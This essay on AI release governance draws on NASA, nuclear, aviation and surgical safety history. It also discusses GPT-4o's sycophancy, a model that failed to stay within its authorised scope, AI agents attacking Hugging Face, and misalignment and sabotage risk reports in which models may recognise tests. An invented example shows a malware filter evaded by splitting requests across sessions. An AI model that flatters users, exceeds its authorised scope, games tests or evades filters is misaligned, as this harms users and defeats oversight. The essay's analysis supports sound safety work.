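Witnesses disagreed about who caused the reversal. McDonald told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, while Mulloy said Thiokol had asked for the break. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

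### How abnormal results came to seem normal

The commission also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them to their superiors. Since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a flight in 1985 damaged some of them, NASA placed a constraint on later launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers.

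In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the disaster differently, drawing on an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. She found that the managers whom the commission accused of breaking rules had followed them, and she called the disaster a mistake rather than misconduct.

In Vaughan's account, engineers first treated each new kind of damage to the boosters as a danger. They then analysed it, found a cause and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The boosters often came back undamaged from the next few flights, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted, although they had originally predicted no damage. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

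An AI developer could do the same with test results. If each release fails a test 10% more often than the last, no single review will show much change, but after ten releases the failure rate will be about 2.6 times what it was.

People outside the booster team didn't correct it, partly because they depended on the team's analysis. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. When a large organisation divides its work among specialists, each group knows little about what the others do, even if nobody hides anything.

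In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson mocks Vaughan's thesis as claiming that administrators just followed their bureaucratic habits. The criticism has some force for the evening before the launch, because Reinartz testified that he personally decided not to tell Aldrich. Aldrich and Mulloy also disagreed about the rules: Aldrich said that critical problems had to come to him, while Mulloy said this one belonged at his own level because it violated no launch criteria. But even the commission found that no system required every level of management to consider waivers, which fits Vaughan's account quite well.

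The two explanations suggest different remedies. If managers held back a warning, engineers need a way to reach senior leadership without going through them. If the managers sincerely believed the problem was normal, someone outside the team needs to compare each result with the original limit and reopen old exceptions. An AI developer can't know in advance which failure it will face, so it should do both.

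### NASA's independent technical authority

After Challenger, the commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office, but its centres kept their own safety organisations, funded by the activities they were supposed to check. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes this weakness as part of the background to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept this, much as it had accepted damaged O-rings. On Columbia's final flight, the foam made a hole in the shuttle's wing, and the seven astronauts aboard died.

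The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent technical authority with complete control over technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick's report for FlightGlobal. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA hurried to respond and began designing a new safety centre before the board had published its report. It then discovered that the centre was not the authority the board wanted. Vaughan says the recommended structure was controversial inside NASA, partly because it didn't fit people's ideas of where accountability should lie.

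NASA later separated technical authority from programme management, and a launch in 2006 showed how this could inform the person making the decision. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go" because they wanted to redesign part of the tank's foam first. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them because he thought the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal. They said publicly that Griffin had heard their views and that they thought the crew could return safely, which it did. Griffin may have taken too much risk, but he knew about the objections he was overruling, whereas Moore and Aldrich never had the chance to consider the objections to launching Challenger.

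The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew. But NASA had lost only two crews in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights without improving anything. NASA also changed the foam and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so the record is weak evidence about the effect of the new authority.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

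The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff formally contest decisions that the agency has already made. An employee writes a "differing professional opinion", which is reviewed by a panel of three, including one member chosen by the employee. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must issue a decision. The employee can then appeal, usually to the agency's top staff official. A separate procedure lets employees withhold their agreement from a document before the agency issues it and put their reasons on record.

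If Thiokol had used a procedure like the second one, its engineer Boisjoly could have attached a page with his objections to Kilminster's recommendation, and Lucas would have had that page before the launch.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the first procedure in 2013. He argued that new information about nearby faults meant the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on them. The agency rejected his opinion and, in September 2014, his appeal. People other than his own managers heard his case, but the process took more than a year, and the plant kept running in the meantime.

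In 2016, seven of the agency's engineers raised a concern about the electrical systems at American reactors through a public petition, which any citizen can file. They evidently thought the internal procedure wasn't enough, though this doesn't prove they distrusted it. Nobody seems to have compared the agency's decisions with and without differing professional opinions, so the case for the procedure rests mostly on its design. An AI developer should copy the independent panel and the appeal, but with a much shorter timetable.

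### Boeing employees who certify Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new aircraft itself, so it lets some people on Boeing's payroll certify parts of Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House of Representatives committee that investigated them obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees in this role reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show whether the pressure led to bad approvals. The committee also found that at least four such employees knew about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a malfunction of the flight-control software later involved in both crashes. The pilot considered the result catastrophic, but none of the four told the FAA.

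Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who could hold the role and by penalising interference with their work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, especially through decisions about salaries and furloughs.

Safety reviewers at an AI developer have even less protection, since they don't represent a regulator and no outside agency has a say in their appointment. The panel's finding suggests that managers responsible for launch dates should not set reviewers' pay or choose which of them to lay off.

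### A model that felt wrong and a model that failed its tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much and endorsed so many bad ideas that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that automated tests had looked good and users in a trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to weigh against the good results and released the update.

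Like Boisjoly, the testers sensed that something was wrong but could not quantify it. They had not specifically warned about flattery, so OpenAI might have missed the problem even if it had listened more closely. OpenAI said afterwards that it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even when it couldn't measure them perfectly. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not describe how a tester who still disagreed could appeal.

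In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was therefore willing to give up a release because of bad safety results. But the decision is weaker evidence of how it treats objections, since the test results were clear and the company was under intense scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A tester who had concerns but no data might still have trouble stopping a launch.

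### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had argued inside OpenAI against new designs that would make it harder to follow a model's reasoning, and Wang had publicly supported slowing AI development.

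Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story, gives the fullest account. On September 1, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that on some of them, Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, were set to disappear. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking designs to him. A week later, it dismissed them in simultaneous meetings.

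The Indian Express (2026) published OpenAI's full statement. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, reports what each researcher says the company told them. The accounts conflict on almost every important point.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Repeated violations of policies on sensitive information, going beyond contact with an outside evaluator | The stated reasons were a pretext |
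| Leaks | An internal investigation found "a significant breach of trust" | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| An executive's email | No objection to Wang's access itself | Wang says this was the reason she heard. She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
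| Explanation | Generally keeps employment matters private | They received nothing in writing about what they had mishandled |

The three had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI dismissed them together after searching their phones. OpenAI praised their willingness to challenge ideas. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. The researchers also deny being The Information's source. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes their letter, in which they say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

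Why OpenAI dismissed them is still in dispute. Balesni believes it was for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Both could be partly right if the three broke a rule that many colleagues also broke and OpenAI enforced it more strictly against its critics. Or they may have done something serious that OpenAI can't describe for legal reasons.

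Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could deter other employees from objecting. In the first section's example, a reviewer objected when she put the chance of harm above 10%. Suppose she now thinks objecting might also get her dismissed, whether or not the model is harmful. Suppose also that dismissal would be 50 times as bad for her as *d*, the penalty for objecting to a harmless model. If she puts the chance of dismissal at 2%, she will object only when she puts the chance of harm above 20%. With a 10% chance of dismissal, her threshold rises to 60%, and with a 20% chance she will never object.

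Her decision depends on the risk she perceives, so an innocent explanation doesn't affect it if she never hears it. If OpenAI had named a specific act, colleagues who had done nothing similar could have felt fairly safe. Since it hasn't, anyone who talks to outside researchers has to guess whether the same could happen to them.

There is some second-hand evidence of such a deterrent effect. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, but frightened employees are unlikely to speak publicly themselves.

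OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to admit outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on thezvi that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so employees would need evidence that is harder to fake that safety advocacy won't hurt their careers. The letter also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would be an easy first step and would help even if the dismissals were justified.

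### What California's law protects

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) lets developers design their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to check what they claim. Officials can check these claims much more easily if employees are free to report false ones to them, and the law protects some employees who do.

Since January 2026, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate, or use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

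If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. NASA's readiness reviews were likewise supposed to put the burden of proof on contractors. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors every quarter.

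The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect an engineer who discovers a danger while building a product. It also doesn't cover outside contractors. A broader California law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, but a dangerous release may not break any law.

The Act also defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The GPT-4o testers' unease would not have qualified. The Act also does not protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator or a journalist. The three OpenAI researchers' internal warnings might count as protected reports, depending on what the researchers said and had reason to believe, but their conversations with Greenblatt probably would not.

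Even a protected employee may get help too late. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra's cyber capabilities within a day of forming them, but someone who used the anonymous channel during such a decision might wait a month for an update. Reporting a danger also doesn't oblige the company to pause.

### A procedure for objections

An AI developer therefore needs an internal procedure that works within days and covers everyone who works on a model.

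| Stage | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | Anyone who has built, tested or reviewed the model | None |
| Pause | A reviewer, or a technical officer on behalf of anyone else | At once, for up to five working days |
| Answer | The person responsible for the disputed claim | Two working days |
| Decision | The chief executive, after speaking to the objector | Before the pause ends |
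| Appeal | The board's safety committee, with advice from a panel of three | One working day to file, ten to decide |

The objector writes down what she saw and what harm it could lead to. She doesn't have to prove that the harm will happen or quantify it, because the team that wants to proceed has to show that its safeguards are good enough. That team answers her in writing, and the chief executive reads both her original objection and the answer, since a manager's summary can present an objection as resolved, as happened with Lucas's.

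If the review group changes its recommendation after an objection, everyone who objected should state in writing whether they still object. Asking whether anyone disagrees, as Reinartz did, isn't enough when people's managers have just overruled them.

A reviewer can start a pause herself if she believes the next step, whether further training, wider internal use or release, could cause severe harm. If another employee asks for a pause, a technical officer decides within a day whether to start one. Like NASA's technical authority, this officer should have a separate budget and no responsibility for launch dates. The officer should also keep a list of every limit the company has waived, and compare new results with the original limits.

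If the chief executive rejects the objection, the pause continues for one more working day so that the objector can appeal. It continues during the appeal if the technical officer or any member of the board committee thinks the appeal is serious. A panel of three experts who had no part in the decision, one chosen by the objector, advises the committee, which can then block the release. Embedded evaluators could serve on the panel.

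OpenAI's worry about a "filibuster" applies here too. The longest possible delay is 16 working days, and an objector can't start a second pause without new evidence. The chief executive can end a pause early if waiting is itself dangerous, for instance if the release fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using, but must tell the committee first. These deadlines are rough guesses, and a developer should adjust them once it sees how long a good answer takes.

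For a year after an employee objects, the company should not dismiss her, cut her pay or lower her performance rating without the committee's approval. An outside lawyer should examine the evidence first, and the employee should get the reasons in writing. She could still lose her job for leaking secrets, but her colleagues would know that someone other than her managers had checked the case. The company should also tell all employees in advance which outsiders they may talk to, about what, and through which apps.

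## Writing down and publishing the reasons

A written record lets others find out what the developer approved and why, even if the people who approved the release have since left the company or remember having fewer doubts than they did. Writing can also improve the decision, since gaps in an argument are often easier to see on paper than in conversation. But someone who already wants the release may write to persuade, and she may leave out her doubts if she expects strangers to read the record.

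### What the record should contain

A short record for an invented release might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim approved | Paying customers may use the model, with its malware filter on, until March 31 |
| Evidence for | The filter stopped 970 of 1,000 test requests for malware |
| Evidence against | An outside tester got past it in an afternoon |
| Assumptions | Criminals will try roughly what the testers tried; staff will notice repeated attempts |
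| Remaining risk | A 4% chance that the model contributes substantially to a serious attack before March 31 |
| Conditions | Staff suspend any account after ten blocked requests; the head of security answers for this |
| Dissents | One reviewer of five would wait for a second test, for reasons she sets out herself |
| What would reverse the decision | Outsiders get past the filter more than five times in a month |

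A reader can check this claim, unlike "The model is safe", because it specifies the users, the safeguard and an end date.

A reader can also work out what the approval depends on. If a filter stops 97% of malware requests, a criminal can still reword his request and try again. If each new wording has a 3% chance of getting through, he has a 78% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. If staff suspend his account after ten blocked requests, his chance with that account falls to 26%, though he can open another. The suspension rule therefore matters at least as much as the filter, and somebody should also test the rule.

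Conditions are easiest to enforce when work can't continue until the company meets them, as when OpenAI paused some Astra work in August 2026. A condition such as "monitor the model closely" doesn't stop any work, so nobody has to decide whether the company has met it.

### Safety cases and risk reports

A longer record needs a structure, and AI developers have borrowed one, the safety case, from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true. For the invented release, these might be that the filter stops most requests, that staff stop people who keep trying, and that thieves can't copy the model and run it without the filter.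 The writer then gives evidence for each smaller claim, along with the assumptions it needs. This lets a critic dispute a single step without disputing the whole argument.

A risk report starts from the possible harms and estimates how much risk remains after the safeguards. Anthropic requires its reports to describe each threat and the evidence about the models and the safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. They must also cover any important departures from the safeguards that the previous report described.

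In practice the two formats overlap. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misaligned models rests on eight claims, much as a safety case would. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, none stronger than "unlikely".

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are independent. Imagine a reviewer who initially puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 20%. She then sees three reassuring results, each three times as likely from a well-behaved model as from a misaligned one. If the results are independent, her estimate should fall to about 1%. If a misaligned model that recognises tests would pass all three for the same reason, they count as one result, and her estimate should fall only to about 8%. (The numbers are invented, but the problem isn't. Anthropic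 lists among the chapter's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.)

Both safety cases and risk reports can turn into advocacy. Someone writing a safety case begins with the conclusion, so she naturally looks for evidence that supports it and may leave out a result that fits none of her smaller claims. People writing a risk report are freer to conclude that the risk is high. But many of the models they assess are already in use, so that conclusion would also be a judgment on their employer's earlier decisions, and people in that position tend to justify those decisions.

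### The safety case for the Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air pipe. The pipe ran close to the fuel tanks, a danger that had been in the aircraft's design for decades.

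The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years before the fire. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He said the people involved generally assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make clear to the Ministry of Defence how much work was unfinished. QinetiQ, which was supposed to act as an independent adviser, did not do its job properly either.

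Defenders of safety cases can reply that this one failed because people did it badly, and Haddon-Cave largely agreed. He thought a careful safety case would have identified the fire danger and prevented the accident, and he wanted to keep the method. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", making them short and easy to understand, and having people who knew the aircraft write them.

The engineer Nancy Leveson blamed the method more. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for confirming evidence, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead. Defenders can answer that a written argument at least makes its weak steps visible, but this is true only if somebody reads it looking for them. Nobody at QinetiQ or the ministry seems to have done that well enough.

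There is little controlled evidence to settle this dispute, but a developer can commission both arguments without settling it. One group could write the case for release while another, with the same access and time, writes the case against. The decision-maker would read both.

### Checklists that worked and checklists that didn't

A form can show that people did a check, or only that they ticked a box. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients at eight hospitals before and after a 19-item surgical checklist was introduced. For example, the team confirmed the patient's identity aloud before each operation, and confirmed that they had counted the sponges and needles before the patient left the room.

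Ontario later made its hospitals publish how often they used such a checklist, which in effect made using the checklist compulsory. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied the results in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
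| How the checklist arrived | Hospitals joined a study and trained their teams | The province required public reporting |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | Fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a fall in deaths of about a fifth to a slight rise, but not with a fall close to that at the first eight hospitals, where deaths fell by almost half.

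The surgeon Lucian Leape suggested in an editorial published with the Ontario study that its hospitals probably hadn't really used the checklist, although they reported using it almost every time. If he was right, observers should find teams skipping items that they record as done, and checklists should help in hospitals that introduce them carefully.

Both predictions have some support. Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, watched 142 operations on children at a hospital whose own records showed perfect compliance with the checklist. No team completed all 13 items due before the first incision, and the average was 4. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, trained staff at two Norwegian hospitals and randomised the order in which surgical departments began to use the checklist. Complications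 fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that difference could be due to chance.

However, this evidence doesn't show what happened inside Ontario's operating rooms. The first study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes may have contributed to its results. At its four richer sites, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. Staff filling in forms without doing the checks is probably part of the explanation, but Ontario's hospitals may also have been doing most of the checks already, which would have left less for the checklist to improve.

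An AI developer could easily repeat Ontario's mistake by announcing that 100% of its releases had a completed safety case. A reviewer can tick "read the transcripts" without reading any. Bluffing would be harder if she had to write down which transcript worried her most and why.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety documentation before frontier training continues treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. (The Nimrod is a reminder that aviation's safety cases are not always rigorous.)

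According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto a run. These managers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for its safety case and the response to any incident in their performance reviews.

This would give research managers a reason to take safety documents seriously, which they may not have now, but also a reason to want documents that look good. A manager whose bonus depends partly on the safety case could have her team investigate an odd result or just describe it reassuringly, which takes less time. OpenAI could reduce the temptation by crediting teams for serious weaknesses they find in their own safety cases.

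Another recommendation, also in IT之家, is that the affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The pause wouldn't depend on anybody's good intentions.

A safety case for training can also go out of date, because the model changes during the run. A team might show convincingly that a model can't write working exploits, but after another month of training that might no longer be true. The case should therefore state when it expires. For instance, the team could have to stop training and write a new case once the model passes half of a set of cyber tests that it currently always fails.

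### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. They found the risk very low but not fully negligible. Two colleagues reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally. METR read an unredacted version and the draft internal review, sent written questions, interviewed key employees, and agreed with the overall assessment.

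According to METR (2025), Anthropic argued in the pilot that its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. This avoids repeating the work for every small update, but someone has to check that each new model falls within the scope.

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. It also saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders can do more good while a company is still revising its argument than after it has finished.

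Anthropic's policy requires far less than this. The company must arrange a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and a report is significantly redacted if readers of only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but it had not done so for the August report, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

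Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, wrote that under such narrow conditions the company would effectively be grading its own homework. They still welcomed the reports, because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. They also noted Anthropic's criticism of its own earlier policy, that the company had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed because doing so triggered burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Triggering the new rule is less burdensome, but some of that incentive remains.

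Timing also limits the required reviews. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having the outside review finished before the board and trust receive the report, which would be better.

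Anthropic asks these reviewers good questions, which other developers could copy. It asks whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is strong, where the reviewers disagree and how the company could reduce the risk. It also asks whether any redactions matter to their disagreements.

METR reviewed two chapters of the August report, though the policy did not clearly require it to. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

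The other chapter was about AI systems that automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarised METR's view as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

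Outsiders agreed with Anthropic, but the more useful finding concerns thresholds. These determine what a company has to do next, so a mistake about one can matter even when the present risk is low.

Anthropic had also changed its definition of the automated research threshold on July 8, a week before the date the August report covers. Under the new definition, AI tools can make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic disclosed the change and explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration and had proved hard to define. That explanation is reasonable, but when a company redefines a limit just before deciding whether it has crossed it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has clarified the limit or weakened it. In such cases, the record should also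 give the answer under the old definition.

### Lawsuits, rivals and attackers

When a developer publishes more of its reasoning, more people can find mistakes in it. But the developer has three reasons to withhold some of it.

One obstacle to writing down reasons is legal. If a reviewer writes that a safeguard might fail and it does, a plaintiff can use her note to argue that the company knew of the danger. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer short records, or want every draft to pass through them so that it stays confidential in court. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives its lawyers another reason to check every sentence about risk. But having no record can look bad too, and a company that wrote down a doubt and answered it carefully is easier to defend than one that ignored it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives honest authors some protection.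 Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

Trade secrets and the risk of misuse are the other two reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both as reasons for showing sensitive information to evaluators instead of publishing it. An account of why a model improved so quickly would help competitors, and a full account of how testers got past a malware filter would help criminals do the same.

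METR's review of automated research shows how much readers can lose when a developer redacts evidence. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They were allowed to disclose this, and they listed which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

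Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster, which would have made the risks worse. He may be right, but the commercial and safety reasons both support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which one was decisive.

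### How much to publish, and when

| | Who can check the reasoning | Effect on candour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication at once | Anyone | Authors have the most reason to hide doubts | Helps rivals and attackers |
| Redaction, with evaluators reading everything | Evaluators; everyone else has to trust them | Authors expect expert questions but fewer hostile readers | The company may redact the evidence that matters most |
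| Full release after a delay | Anyone, eventually | Authors still expect readers, but later | Too late to change the decision |

Redaction with outside access is the best of these for most safety evidence, provided that the evaluators can say how the redactions affected their conclusions. Readers learn much more from such a statement than from seeing that text has been blacked out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

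Delayed release, unlike redaction, would eventually let everyone check whether the evaluators had been right. The Federal Reserve releases its transcripts after five years, but that would be a very long delay in AI, where a training method may be common knowledge after two. Some details should stay secret for longer, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard that other models still use.

Someone outside the company should also keep the original, since the company would have an incentive to tidy the text before releasing it. The company could give an evaluator a complete copy on the day of the decision, and the evaluator could later check the published version against it. California's law already requires developers to publish safety documents and to keep the unredacted versions for five years.

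On the day it releases the model, a developer could publish the claim, the remaining risk, most of the conditions and the results that would reverse the decision, because these parts of the record usually contain few secrets.

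## Testing whether the sign-off works

A full record of a release shows what the reviewers concluded, but not whether they would have noticed a serious problem. To find out, the developer has to compare the reviewers' work with something the reviewers don't control, such as what happens after the release or flaws that somebody has planted in their files. Many of these comparisons depend on what people write down during a review, so it helps to follow one review from beginning to end first.

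### One invented release

In an invented example, a developer plans to sell a coding model that remembers each customer's earlier sessions, with a filter meant to stop it from writing malware. Before they meet, five reviewers privately estimate the chance that the filter is inadequate. The coordinator has told them to count it as inadequate if someone with ordinary programming skills could get working malware out of the model within a day. Without a definition, their estimates might differ only because they were answering different questions.

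The five reviewers' estimates are 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The average is 23%, a figure none of them gave. The median (the middle estimate) is 10%, and it would still be 10% if the highest estimate were 99%. If the company's rule were to release only when this chance is below 15%, it could release using the median but not the average. Anyone who could choose between the two after seeing the estimates could therefore decide whether the release goes ahead.

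The coordinator can't tell from either figure why two of the estimates are so high, so she asks the reviewer who estimated 60%, in confidence, to explain her reasons early in the meeting. The reviewer agrees. Two days earlier, this reviewer had split requests for malware into harmless-looking pieces and sent them in separate sessions. Six of her eight attempts worked, because the filter checks one session at a time while the model retains all of them. She hadn't written this up yet. The reviewer who estimated 30% then mentions that engineers had used about 600 of the 1,000 official test requests to tune the filter. The filter blocked 970 of the 1,000, but because of that tuning, the result is weak evidence of how it will handle new requests.

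Together, these facts are worse than either reviewer realised. Suppose each would have said 10% without her own discovery. In odds, 10% is 1 to 9, 30% is 3 to 7 and 60% is 3 to 2, so the split requests multiplied one reviewer's odds by 13.5, and the reused test requests multiplied the other's by about 3.9. If the two facts are independent evidence, someone who knows both should multiply 1/9 by both numbers, which gives odds of about 5.8 to 1, or 85%.

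The calculated figure is higher than any of the five estimates, so no average of them could have produced it. But the calculation would be wrong if the reviewer at 60% were just more pessimistic than her colleagues, and the coordinator can't tell whether that is the case until she hears the reasons.

After the discussion, the reviewers privately make new estimates of 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 75%. These estimates are still below 85%, partly because eight attempts isn't many and partly because the reviewer who made the attempts knows the filter unusually well. An ordinary programmer might not think of splitting the request.

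All five vote against the planned release. Four vote for a smaller one, with the memory switched off, to 200 business customers whose identities the company has checked. The fifth would wait for a new test of the filter. The coordinator then asks for estimates for the smaller release, because the earlier ones were for the release they rejected. The new estimates range from 4% to 20%.

The chief executive approves the smaller release for 60 days. By day 30, a team that didn't build the filter must test it on 500 new requests, including split ones. The memory stays off until the filter can read across sessions and stops at least 95% of split requests. The head of security is accountable for both conditions.

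Before the release, the chief executive explains his decision to the board's safety committee. An embedded evaluator who has read the votes and the reasons attends, and asks how staff would notice a customer who splits a request across several accounts. The chief executive doesn't know, and the committee makes him add a weekly search for linked accounts. If he had only needed to inform the committee after the release, the evaluator would have asked when 200 customers were already using the model.

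### Measuring a year of reviews

An auditor who wants to know whether the company usually reviews models this well has to look at many releases. Five measures are fairly easy to collect, but staff can improve all five without reviewing models any better.

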